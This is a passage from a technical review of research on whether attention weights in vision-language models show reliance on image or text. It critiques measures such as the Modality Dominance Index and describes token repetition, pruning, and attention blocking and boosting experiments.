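Restrepo and colleagues measured models' attention and tested their behaviour. They gave six models a medical image with its clinical text and asked for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The data were 10,000 chest X-rays with radiology reports and 2,000 eye scans with notes on possible glaucoma. They then replaced either the image or the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

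Replacing the text changed many more answers than replacing the image. For the X-rays, replacing the text lowered the performance of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 by more than 20 points. Their negative flip rate, a measure of how often correct answers become wrong, exceeded 0.60. Replacing the image had little effect. This is good evidence that the models followed the text, although following a radiologist's report can be reasonable.

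The attention analysis adds much less. Restrepo and colleagues present a single case, chosen to reflect a tendency they observed. Attention to image tokens stayed similar while the model wrote "yes", "condition" and "is", whereas attention to the text varied from word to word. They see this as support for the view that images have minimal influence. But steady attention may mean that the model uses the same information from the image at each step, and that information could still be decisive. Connecting stability with influence would require comparing attention between cases where replacing the image changed the answer and cases where it did not.

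### Attention during long reasoning

Some recent models write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) tracked attention to the image during such reasoning in two Qwen3-VL models and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6V-Flash. They used 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: MathVista (mathematical problems with diagrams), HallusionBench (images altered to mislead models), and MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions).

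Raghu and Pandev averaged attention over heads but used only six layers per model. They chose the layers whose attention best distinguished the part of an image containing the answer from the rest, based on 100 separate images with marked regions. These were the first six layers in the Qwen models and layers 15 to 20 in GLM. They then measured the attention mass on the image at seven points between the first word of the reasoning and the last word of the answer.

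The attention mass fell in every combination of model and benchmark, and in at least 94 percent of the responses in each combination. The smallest relative loss was 64.6 percent (from 0.125 to 0.044), for the smaller Qwen model on HallusionBench, and the largest was 90.9 percent (from 0.099 to 0.009), for the larger Qwen model on MMMU-Pro.

Part of this decline occurs because the text gets longer. Raghu and Pandev measure the image's share of all attention, including attention to the reasoning itself. If a model always spread its attention evenly over all tokens and started with 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image's share would be 91 percent at the start and 20 percent after 4,000 words of reasoning, counting one token per word. That is a 78 percent drop, even though each image token still gets as much attention as each text token. The reasoning may also contain a description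 of the picture. Once the model has written that an angle measures 40 degrees, it can use that sentence instead of the diagram, and this counts as attention to text.

Attention to the image fell overall, but the data don't show a shift away from its relevant parts. In both Qwen models, the share of the image's attention that went to regions marked as relevant rose slightly on average, and in GLM it hardly changed. Raghu and Pandev argue that the decline is specific to relevant evidence because attention to these regions also fell, by 56.8 to 90.8 percent. But the regions could have lost attention simply because the whole image did.

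How this attention related to accuracy depended on the task. On HallusionBench, wrong answers had less cumulative attention to the image than right ones in all three models, by 0.75 to 1.05 standard deviations. On MathVista, wrong answers began with more attention to the image, but this difference disappeared or reversed during the reasoning, and the cumulative totals did not differ significantly.

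Length alone does not seem to explain the association. When Raghu and Pandev predicted correctness from both length and cumulative image attention, more attention still went with a higher chance of a correct answer in 148 of 180 fits. However, image attention did not reliably improve predictions on new tasks. They also predicted errors from the uncertainty of the model's words, testing each predictor on a different benchmark from the one used to fit it. Adding measures of image attention improved these predictions in only 4 of 18 cases. Rejecting confident answers with very low image attention reduced errors among the remaining answers on MMMU-Pro but increased them on MathVista, perhaps because the model no longer needs the diagram in a mathematical problem once it has extracted the numbers.

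These results concern correctness, not preference. HallusionBench comes closest to testing preference because its altered images can contradict what a model has learned. The association with attention was also clearest on that benchmark. Raghu and Pandev describe their evidence as correlational and propose interventions to test whether keeping attention on the image would improve the answers.

### Does attention track the preferred source?

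*DyCo-RL* (2026) reports a similar association for individual words in a model's reasoning. Among words meant to describe the image, the image's share of attention was 0.13 higher for correct words than for wrong ones at the same position in the response. Among words that depended on the textual context, the text's share was 0.12 higher for correct words. *DyCo-RL* presents these results as descriptive.

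*When Language Overrules* sorts questions by MDI into five equal groups and tests LLaVA-1.5-7B on each group with and without the image. Accuracy was 15 percent with the image and 20 percent without it in the lowest-MDI group, and 30 percent with it and 10 percent without it in the highest. The paper concludes that the model neglects images most when they matter most. But the model benefited most from the image in the highest-MDI group, where image tokens received relatively little attention, so a high MDI did not mean that it ignored the image. The accuracies have no error bars and come from one model, so the trend is uncertain.

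Zhang, Ma and colleagues make the strongest claim about preference, that attention patterns "give rise to modality preference". Their Attention Ratio is visual attention divided by total attention. They compare it with the Vision Ratio, the share of consistent answers in MC² that follow the photograph, and report that the trends of the two ratios closely align.

The comparison covers only two of the 20 open models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With two models, even a quantity unrelated to the answers has a 50% chance of ranking them in the right order. Comparing the eight tasks within each model would provide more data points, but they would still come from two models that also differ in their training data and image encoders.

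Zhang, Ma and colleagues compute mean attention scores over the token positions of both modalities, which could refer to totals or to averages per token. Visual attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's last layers on MMMU-Pro would be 54 percent of the total under the first reading and 3 percent under the second.

The image's total share of attention and the MDI can relate to behaviour in opposite ways. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a much lower Vision Ratio than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, meaning that it follows the photograph less often. In *When Language Overrules*, the image also receives a smaller share of attention in LLaVA than in Qwen, at 28.4 and 54.4 percent in the last layers. Yet the MDI shows more text dominance in Qwen. The same is true in the first and middle layers. This comparison covers only two models, and the attention and the answers come from different benchmarks, but it still gives a reason not to infer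 a preference for text from a high MDI.

If the Attention Ratio tracked the Vision Ratio across many models, including models not used to find the relation, a researcher could estimate a new model's preference from its attention. Attention might still not predict individual answers. Models that attend more to images might follow them more often on average, even if each model's attention were the same whether it followed the image or the text. Testing whether attention predicts individual answers would require comparing one model's attention when it follows the image with its attention when it follows the text, at equal relative uncertainty.

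Even a correlation would not show that attention produces the preference. A better image encoder could both increase attention to the image and make the model more certain about the image's content. This is a serious possibility because Vision Ratios rise with performance on visual benchmarks. An earlier layer might also resolve the conflict and cause later heads to attend to the selected source.

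An experiment by Zhang, Ma and colleagues shows that a change outside the attention weights can affect both attention and which modality the model follows. They recorded the model's running vectors under an instruction to use the text and under an instruction to use the image, and averaged the difference. Adding a scaled version of this difference to the running vectors in one layer raised the share of items on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text from 35.4 to 63.6 percent. In an example they examined, it also increased attention to the text. They did not set the attention weights directly, so the added vector may have changed the answers partly through attention, or attention may merely have changed along with the answers. One could separate these possibilities by adding the same vector while holding the attention weights in later layers at their original values.

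## What happens to attention when the input is changed

An image and a question differ in length, content and position, so attention totals from ordinary prompts cannot show which of these differences affect attention. Experimenters can instead change one feature of the input and record the attention again. If they also record the model's answers, they can see whether attention and behaviour change together.

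### Repeating the same tokens

*When Language Overrules* attributes text dominance largely to attention dilution. On this account, attention spreads thinly across the many redundant tokens that images and recordings produce. The paper tested this by repeating the non-text tokens in each prompt 5 and 10 times while leaving the text unchanged, which added tokens but no new content. The table gives the Modality Dominance Index (MDI), the ratio of attention per text token to attention per non-text token, in the last two layers. The shares of attention are calculated from the paper's other index, the AEI, and the average token counts.

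| Non-text input | MDI, 1 copy | MDI, 5 copies | MDI, 10 copies | Its share of attention, 1 copy (%) | Share, 5 copies (%) | Share, 10 copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 | 49 | 35 | 59 |
| Time series | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Graph | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 14 | 19 | 19 |

The MDI rose in all three models, and in the graph model it went from below 1 to above 1. The paper takes this as support for dilution. But in all three models, the repeated input's total share of attention was also larger with ten copies than with one. *Qwen Look Again* (2025) states as a theorem that repeating visual tokens increases visual attention, and proposes repeating them to make models use the image more. The same manipulation therefore counts as a shift towards text by the MDI but away from text by total share of attention.

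### Why the index rises with the number of tokens

Part of the rise may come from the way the MDI averages over heads. Within one head, softmax divides every weight by the same sum, which cancels when one weight is divided by another. If a text token has the score $s_{\text{text}}$ and each image token the score $s_{\text{image}}$, the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{a_{\text{text}}}{a_{\text{image}}}=e^{\,s_{\text{text}}-s_{\text{image}}}$$

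The per-token ratio in a single head does not depend on the number of image tokens, so repeating the image cannot change it as long as the scores stay the same. If the image tokens have different scores, the average of their exponentials replaces $e^{s_{\text{image}}}$, and exact copies leave that average unchanged.

The MDI, however, averages the weights over all heads before it divides. Take one text token and $n$ image tokens, and let $r_h$ be the ratio above in head $h$. The text token's weight in that head is $r_h/(r_h+n)$ and each image token's weight is $1/(r_h+n)$, so the ratio of the averages is

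$$R(n)=\frac{\sum_h r_h/(r_h+n)}{\sum_h 1/(r_h+n)}$$

This is a weighted average of the heads' ratios, in which head $h$ counts in proportion to $1/(r_h+n)$. When $n$ is small, a head that strongly favours text has a large denominator and counts for little. As $n$ grows, the heads come to count almost equally, and $R(n)$ rises towards the plain average of the $r_h$. $R(n)$ stays constant only if all heads have the same ratio.

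Suppose a model has two attention heads and every image token scores 0 in both. The text token scores 5 in head A, so its weight there is always 148 times that of an image token. It scores −5 in head B, so its weight there is always 0.007 times that of an image token.

| Image tokens | Text weight in head A | Text weight in head B | Averaged ratio | Image's share of attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
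| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.001 | 8.8 | 53 |
| 100 | 0.597 | 0.0001 | 42.6 | 70 |

Increasing the number of image tokens from 10 to 100 makes the averaged ratio almost five times as large, although neither head's preference changes. The image's share of attention also rises, as it did for most of the repeated inputs. Averaging over layers has the same effect as averaging over heads. Real heads that put most of their weight on the first token would behave like head A, because the index counts that token as text.

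The same argument implies that, if the scores stay fixed, $m$ copies can multiply the MDI by at most $m$, because they can only lower the text's attention mass and raise that of the repeated input. The time-series and graph results stay within this limit, but the audio model's MDI became 5.8 times as large with five copies, so its scores must have changed. This would be expected, since each copy occupies a new position and later copies can draw on earlier ones, so their vectors are no longer identical. *When Language Overrules* itself cautions that repetition may affect position encoding and the normalisation inside layers. It is therefore unknown how much of the rise comes from averaging and how much from changed scores, but computing the ratio for each head would separate the two.

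### Higher resolution and the DSMD correction

Higher image resolution has a similar effect on the index. He, Liao and colleagues call this the scaling paradox in *Diagnosing the Curse*, an abstract from a 2026 workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference. The number of image tokens grows with the square of the side length, and per-token measures then show extreme text dominance, which He and colleagues consider spurious and attribute to the growing denominator. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a larger denominator does not change the ratio in a single head with fixed scores. The index can drift only if it is averaged over unlike heads or layers, or if the scores change, which is likely when a sharper image contains new detail.

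He et al. propose a correction, Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance (DSMD), which groups inputs with similar token counts and analyses attention within each group. It also weights layers by accuracy, so that those behind correct answers count for more. They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL with images from 112 to 896 pixels on each side, a 64-fold increase in area. They report that the spurious divergence disappeared and that DSMD reflected the point where higher resolution stopped helping.

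Comparing inputs of similar length is a sensible remedy within one modality. It is less useful for comparing an 80-token recording with a 3,584-token video, because the two would rarely fall into the same group. The attention measure is also weighted by accuracy, so its agreement with the benefit of higher resolution is weaker evidence that attention alone tracks that benefit.

### More attention to the image, but not better answers

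If repeating an input made a model neglect it, accuracy should fall. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B two or three copies of each image after the question. They used NaturalBench, which groups related image-question pairs and counts a group as correct only if the model gets every pair right. The extra copies raised accuracy only slightly, from 27.0 percent with one copy to 28.1 with two and 28.0 with three.

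The order of the prompt mattered more. Accuracy rose to 35.1 percent when the question came after the image instead of before it, even though the answering position attended less to the image. In the layer where this attention was highest, it was 0.237 with the question first and 0.094 with the question last. Token counts cannot distort this comparison because they are the same in both orders.

Abhinandan and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention to the question, which peaked at 0.068 when the question came first and 0.148 when it came last. They argue that the model processed the image adequately but made too little use of the question. They measured attention on 150 pairs that the model answered correctly only when the question came last, so the results show that high attention to an image can occur with wrong answers, but not how often it does.

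Another copy of the image may be more useful in the middle of a long answer. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted the image again at four points in a model's reasoning. Attention to visual tokens jumped immediately in the example they plot, and average accuracy across models and benchmarks was about 1.5 percent higher than with uninterrupted reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" also raised attention to the image, even though it added only text, but it improved accuracy less.

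Tian and colleagues conclude that fading attention to the image is the fundamental cause of the errors. Their data fit this explanation, but each insertion also interrupts the reasoning and may prompt the model to check its work. The attention curve comes from one randomly selected problem, while the accuracies are averages, so the results do not show that the answers improved where attention rose.

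### What dilution does and does not explain

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, each weight must shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. This dilution shrinks the weights of both text and image tokens, so by itself it favours neither.

A single relevant token can lose most of its attention weight as irrelevant tokens are added. A token that scores 5 above all others receives 60 percent of the weight among 100 tokens but only 1.5 percent among 10,000. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that this kind of dispersion causes models to miss the right document in a very long prompt. One remedy it examines multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, so the gap between the best score and the rest widens as the collection grows.

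Even then, the output may be unaffected. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a head's value matrix can remove the contribution of irrelevant tokens, even though they still take up attention weight. Copies of an image, by contrast, carry much the same values as the original, so in a head with fixed scores, repeating the image weakens the text's contribution and strengthens the image's. This is the opposite of what the MDI suggests.

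### Discarding image tokens

If redundant tokens cause text dominance, removing them should reduce it. *When Language Overrules* tested this with two pruning methods that rely on attention. FastV, from *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024), discards the image tokens that receive the least attention in an intermediate layer. FasterVLM makes its selection earlier, before the language model receives the image, and keeps the patches that receive the most attention from a summary token in the image encoder. The paper compared both with random selection. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro, with the MDI again from the last two layers:

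| Image tokens removed (%) | Selection | MDI | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 15.63 | 33.23 |
| 50 | random | 8.98 | 31.30 |
| 50 | FastV | 8.91 | 33.23 |
| 50 | FasterVLM | 8.84 | 33.30 |
| 90 | random | 3.49 | 30.29 |
| 90 | FastV | 3.51 | 33.35 |
| 90 | FasterVLM | 3.46 | 33.70 |

Removing 90 percent of the tokens lowered the MDI to about 3.5 whichever tokens remained, but accuracy was about 3 points lower with random selection than with either of the other methods. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model showed the same pattern, with an MDI of about 3.7 in all three cases and accuracies of 31.5, 33.9 and 34.3 percent. Two runs can therefore have the same index but different accuracy. The index can also change while accuracy stays almost the same, as when FastV reduced the index by more than three quarters.

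The token counts imply that the image's total share of attention roughly halved, to about 12 percent, although *When Language Overrules* describes the lower MDI as a restored balance. Head averaging also predicts a lower MDI, since going from 100 to 10 image tokens in the two-head example reduces the ratio from 42.6 to 8.8. The experiment confirms that the MDI depends on the number of tokens, but it gives no evidence that the model came to rely more on the image.

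Two further tests give partly different results. On MMBench, an image benchmark with easier questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 73.4 percent correctly with all image tokens. With a quarter of the tokens left, it reached 73.6 percent with informed selection and 70.6 with random selection. That gap amounts to 15 of the 500 questions. The other test used 2,000 questions about videos and kept half of the video tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

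| Video tokens kept | MDI | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 523.83 | 61 |
| Half, most attended | 271.68 | 64 |
| Half, random | 313.70 | 58 |

Here the better selection also had the lower MDI. The method partly explains the lower MDI, because keeping the most attended tokens should raise the average attention per remaining token. But random selection also cut the MDI by 40 percent, and accuracy fell by 3 points, so lowering the MDI did not reliably improve accuracy on videos either.

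Informed selection does not always outperform simpler methods. In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), random selection and simple pooling, which merges tokens instead of choosing among them, outperformed purpose-built methods such as FastV on nearly two thirds of the benchmarks. *RI-Prune* (2026) found that on tasks with several images, FastV was only marginally better than chance at keeping tokens relevant to the answer. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026) compared groups of image tokens that had nearly the same average attention but differed in how stable their attention scores were. Performance still depended on which group was removed. Attention evidently contains some information about which patches matter, but how much depends on the task and the model.

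The removal formula for a single token also holds for a group, using the group's combined weight and weighted average value. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) bases its pruning method on the group formula. The formula explains why a model can lose many tokens without harm. Deleting many tokens with a large combined weight hardly matters if their average value is close to what the head would output anyway, as may be true of neighbouring patches of blue sky. Deleting a few tokens with unusual values can matter much more. The effects of single deletions don't add up to the effect of deleting the group, because all the deleted tokens share one correction for the lost weight.

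### Removing the image altogether

*When Language Overrules* sorted questions into five groups by MDI. Removing the image reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy most in the group with the highest MDI, which the paper interprets as misallocated attention. If that is right, more attention to the image should improve the answers in this group. It might, since the model still got 70 percent of those questions wrong, but removing the image does not test this. A simpler interpretation is that MDI does not measure how much the model uses the image.

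Question length could produce the pattern even if attention is not misallocated. For the same split of attention between text and image, a shorter question has a higher MDI. Short questions may also contain fewer clues and depend more on the image, in which case both their MDI and the benefit of the image would be higher. Comparing only questions of similar length, as DSMD does with token counts, would test this explanation.

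The groups of questions also seem to be very small. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 5 percent, which is what groups of 20 would produce. If the groups were that size, the model answered six questions correctly with the image and two without it in the highest group, and three with it and four without it in the lowest. Even if removing the image changed four answers in the highest group from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance one time in eight.

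It is also unclear which layers the test used. The highest group covers MDI values from 6.0 to 15.6, but the benchmark average for the last two layers is 15.63. Except through rounding, an average cannot exceed the highest value, so if the questions are representative, their values probably come from other layers.

The paper illustrates its interpretation with two biology questions put to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model recognised cilia in a micrograph, with an MDI of 2.3 and 54 percent of its attention on the image. It misread a labelled diagram of a neuron, with an MDI of 7.1 and 72 percent of its attention on the text. These examples suggest that a high MDI goes with errors, but in the test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy with the image was twice as high in the group with the highest MDI as in the group with the lowest.

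### Noise, blank and blurred images

*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares attention maps for the question "Is there a bed in the image?" when it is asked with a real photograph, with random noise and with no image. The maps looked similar in all three cases. Most of the attention went to special tokens with little content, and text received more than 90 percent of the total even with the real photograph. The team thinks this explains why models rely on what they have learned from text instead of the picture.

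However, a model can give two inputs similar attention weights and still use them differently. Suppose a head gives the image a weight of 0.1 whether it shows a bedroom, a garden or noise, and everything else in the model favours "yes" by 0.2. A garden whose value vector favours "no" by 3 contributes 0.3 and changes the answer to "no". Noise with a value vector near zero leaves the answer at "yes". The attention maps are identical, even though only the garden changes the answer. A model whose heads mostly attend to attention sinks would produce similar maps for almost any input.

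The behavioural part of the study is more informative. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models about the colour, shape and number of 80 kinds of object, again with meaningless images or no image. The models still answered, and favoured "white", "round" and "many". This shows which answers a model defaults to without visual evidence, but not that these answers override the evidence of a clear photograph.

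A model can also depend heavily on the image while giving much of its attention to the text. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model received a photograph and a generic request to describe it. The request made up less than 5 percent of the tokens but received over 60 percent of the attention. Since the request contained nothing specific to the photograph, correct details in the description had to come from the image, either directly or through request tokens that had already taken up information from it.

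Attention within the image may also follow a fixed pattern. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) found that with a black image, fewer than 10 percent of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the relevance scores, which trace each token's influence through all the layers. Other meaningless images gave the same uneven distribution. Similar concentration on a real photograph is therefore not evidence that the model has found the part that matters.

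Blurring an image weakens its evidence and considerably changes a model's preference. It leaves the number of tokens the same, so the change does not come from token count, which strongly affects the MDI. In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), increasing damage to the image lowered a Qwen3 model's accuracy only gradually when the model had the image alone. When a contradictory text accompanied the image, the same damage made the model's answers switch sharply from the image to the text. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) found that preference shifted towards the text when the image was blurred and towards the image when the text was corrupted. Mild blur reversed Qwen3.5-4B's preference on scanned documents, where the answer is in fine print, but the preference changed more gradually on other kinds of image.

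## Blocking and boosting attention to one modality

Blurring or repeating an image changes the model's input, so any effect on attention is mixed with other effects. Experimenters can keep the input fixed and change the attention weights while the model runs, which tests more directly whether the weights affect the answer.

### How attention blocking works

To block attention, an experimenter first chooses the source tokens, such as those of the image, and the target tokens that should no longer draw on them, such as the last token of the prompt. The experimenter also chooses a range of layers. In these layers, the experimenter sets every score between a target and a source to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero and raises the target's other weights. If the model's original answer had the probability $p_1$ and now has $p_2$, the relative change is

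$$\frac{p_2-p_1}{p_1}\times 100\%$$

A drop from 0.90 to 0.36 is a change of −60 percent. A drop from 0.90 to 0.63 is a change of −30 percent, but the model would still give the same answer.

Some experimenters set the weights to zero after the softmax instead, which leaves the other weights unchanged and can give considerably different results. In the earlier example, where a sentence supports answer A and an image supports B, the head's output was −0.2. Blocking the sentence before the softmax moved the output to −3, while blocking it after the softmax removes only the sentence's contribution of 0.4 and moves the output to −0.6. The remaining weights then sum to 0.2, but in an ordinary run the weights always sum to 1. Either method can put the model in a state that did not occur in training, which may cause some of the damage.

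Blocking attention to a source in all layers and from all later tokens is almost the same as deleting the source. If the model can read the colour in the strawberry picture, it will probably answer "blue" once attention to the false sentence is blocked this way, just as it would if the sentence were missing. That answer does not explain why the model preferred the sentence. Blocking attention in only some layers or positions is more informative.

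### From the image to the question to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used partial blocking to trace how information from a photograph reaches the answer. They tested four LLaVA models on about 5,500 questions of six types, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. For each model, they used only questions it answered correctly. They applied the block to nine neighbouring layers at a time, moving through the model. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

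Blocking the last token's attention to the question lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to about 30 percent, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking its attention to the image hardly changed the probability for most types of question. The largest effects came from blocking the question tokens' attention to the image. Doing this in a window around the first few layers lowered the probability by about 60 percent on average. Doing it around the tenth layer lowered the probability by about 21 percent for four of the six question types and by less for the other two.

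Most of the information from the image reaches the last token through the words of the question, so low attention from the last token to the image is no evidence that the model ignored the image.

Some models lack this route. In the Qwen2.5-VL prompts described in Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, the text comes before the image, so image information has to reach the answer directly or through the few tokens that follow the image.

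Zhang, Yadav and colleagues also separated the patches that show the objects in question from the rest of the image. Blocking the rest caused most of the early drop, and blocking the relevant patches caused most of the later one. They conclude that the question tokens first take up general information about the whole image and then details of the relevant objects.

Part of the early drop may come from a disturbance to the attention weights rather than from the missing information. *When Language Overrules* reports that the image received 82.5 percent of the answer tokens' attention in the first two layers of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model. If the question tokens attend similarly, blocking the image before the softmax would multiply their remaining weights by 5.7. One could test whether this contributes to the drop by keeping the original weights and replacing the image's value vectors with those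 of an unrelated photograph.

### Layers that can replace one another

The layers that matter differ between models. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL3.5-8B to list the objects in a photograph or to give the coordinates of a box around one. For their main tests, they selected 2,248 objects that all three models recognised in the original photograph but not after the team digitally removed them. Correct answers therefore depended on seeing the object rather than guessing it from the background.

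They then blocked attention from all tokens after the image to the patches that showed the object, in groups of four layers. This did the most damage in the early to middle layers of the LLaVA models, where blocking later layers had little effect, and in the middle to late layers of InternVL. The same decline in attention to the image in later layers could therefore be harmless in LLaVA but harmful in InternVL.

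Blocking a single layer did less damage than blocking a group of layers, and the models' ability to name objects remained largely stable. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the models gather information about an object over several layers. If so, neighbouring layers can make up for a blocked one, and an unchanged answer does not show that attention in that layer was unused.

Another of their experiments used InternVL, which receives each photograph both as a small overview and as a set of detailed sections. The team replaced the object's tokens with an average image vector, which removes the object's information before it enters the language model. Doing this only in the overview lowered accuracy in naming objects by 9.5 percentage points, and doing it only in the detailed sections lowered it by 6.6 points. Doing both lowered it by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate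 effects. A sentence that influences an answer through two routes could similarly appear unimportant if an experimenter blocks only one at a time.

### One token at a time

These experiments do not track attention across longer answers, in which a model may need different sources for different words. Gupta and colleagues built a task called Fruit-Math to test this. Each item pairs one of more than 900 photographs of fruit with a math puzzle. The model has to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle in two sentences with fixed wording. The photograph and the puzzle are unrelated, so it is clear which source the model needs for each part of the answer. The team tested two LLaVA-OneVision and two Qwen2.5-VL models.

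For every generated token, attention was averaged over all layers and heads, then summed separately for the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the words already written. Each source's average over all steps and items was then subtracted from its values. The results show when attention to a source rises or falls relative to its own average, but not which source receives more attention.

Attention to the image was 0.030 to 0.063 higher when the models wrote the fruit's name than when they wrote the words just before it. Attention to the puzzle rose by 0.075 to 0.130 for the numerical answer in three models, but by only 0.009 in the smallest. Attention to the instruction rose between the two tasks, and attention to earlier words of the answer grew steadily. When the team asked for the puzzle's answer first, attention to the puzzle peaked before attention to the image. On pairs of questions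 about a chart, attention to the image peaked once for each answer.

A peak in attention to a source does not always mean the model needs that source for the next word. Attention to the image stayed high for one more step after the fruit's name, because the name was then the model's latest input. A peak also does not imply that the model uses the source well. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved less than 4 percent of the puzzles, so their attention to the puzzle usually peaked while they were writing a wrong answer.

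To test whether the peaks matter, the team blocked the image in all layers at particular steps. The table shows what percentage of the time the models named the fruit correctly.

| Tokens that cannot draw on the image | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Current token, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
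| All tokens after the image, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| All tokens after the image, in the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Accuracy fell sharply when the block coincided with the peak but not when it came just before. In the two 7B models, blocking all tokens after the image lowered accuracy by about 18 points more than blocking only the current one, so some information reached the fruit's name through tokens in between. But blocking only the current token also lowered accuracy considerably, unlike in LLaVA-1.5-13B. The direct route may matter more in these models, or the effect may be larger because the team blocked all layers instead of nine.

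The wrong answers show what the models did without the image. With the image blocked for all later tokens, LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" about 62 percent of the time, so some of its remaining correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The 0.5B model named something from the puzzle, such as cats or chairs, in 50 to 60 percent of its responses. It did so because the image was unavailable, though the pattern looks like a preference for text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often denied that there was a fruit to name. It sometimes went on to claim that no image had been provided, although the block had ended by then. It could now read its own denial, so a block at one step can also affect later steps through the text the model generated.

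Blocking other parts of the input caused different failures. Without access to the instruction between the two tasks, LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered the puzzle 0.2 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 1.2 percent, down from about 84 percent. Without access to its own earlier words, LLaVA-OneVision-7B often repeated phrases such as "the fruit in the" and named the fruit correctly only 16.3 percent of the time. Blocking the first token did no harm, although it received about 0.3 of the attention in one example. Gupta and colleagues define blocking as setting weights to zero after the softmax, so removing an attention sink with a small value vector barely changes a head's output.

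Small gains in these results may not be real. Blocking the instruction after LLaVA-OneVision-7B had named the fruit seemed to raise fruit accuracy from 64.9 to 70.7 percent. The block cannot have improved a name the model had already written, so the difference may come from how the team selected or scored the responses. The similar gains in the last row of the table could have the same cause.

### Boosting attention

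Boosting multiplies the attention weights on one source by a factor $\beta$ and rescales all weights so that they sum to 1 again. This is equivalent to adding $\log\beta$ to the source's scores before the softmax, and blocking before the softmax corresponds to $\beta=0$. If the source originally has the share $p$ of a head's attention, its weights grow by the effective factor

$$\gamma=\frac{\beta}{1-p+\beta p}$$

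Gupta and colleagues recorded a share of 0.0756 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and used $\beta=50$, which gives an effective factor of 10.6. In a head with this share, the boosted source would receive 80 percent of the attention, and all other tokens would keep about a fifth of their weight. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a share of 0.0718 and $\beta=200$, the boosted source would receive 94 percent. These boosts largely override the heads' original distribution of attention.

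The team tested boosting on photographs with captions that misstate where an object is. The model had to report the position shown in the photograph and then the one stated in the caption. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mainly to the caption while reporting both positions, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B shifted its attention from the photograph to the caption. The team boosted attention to the photograph at the first token of the first position and to the caption at the first token of the second. For comparison, they also boosted attention to the photograph throughout the response. The table gives the percentage of items on which the model reported both positions correctly.

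| Model | No boosting | Photograph boosted throughout | Each source boosted when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3 | 8.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 16.1 | 53.4 |

Brief boosts helped all three models, and the model with the least suitable attention pattern gained the most. Boosting attention to the photograph throughout lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the caption from 81.4 to 30.7 percent. Its accuracy on the photograph also fell, from 55.7 to 29.0 percent, probably because the instruction and the model's own earlier words received too little attention. Kang and colleagues similarly saw performance fall when they moved attention from visual sinks to other image tokens in all heads.

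The brief boosts also depend on information from the experimenter, who knows which source each part of the fixed-form response should describe. When a user asks for the strawberry's colour without naming a source, someone has to choose which source to boost, and that choice may determine the answer.

It is also unclear which of the two boosts helped. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on the caption rose from 54.1 to 84.5 percent, although the model had already attended mainly to the caption. In some examples, the unboosted model attributed the caption's position to the photograph and then gave a different position for the caption. Boosting the photograph could correct the answer about the photograph, and thereby the answer about the caption. Testing each boost separately would show which one helped.

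A successful boost shows that attention can control the model's preference, but not that too little attention caused the original error. Suppose a sentence and a picture each receive a weight of 0.5 in a head. The sentence favours "red" by 1 and the picture favours "blue" by 0.8, so "red" wins by 0.5 to 0.4. Raising the picture's weight to 0.6 lowers the sentence's to 0.4, and "blue" wins by 0.48 to 0.40. The original weights were equal, so the model favoured the sentence because of the difference in values. A weak image encoder could produce such a difference, and the extra attention would compensate for it.

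### Attention and the usefulness of facts

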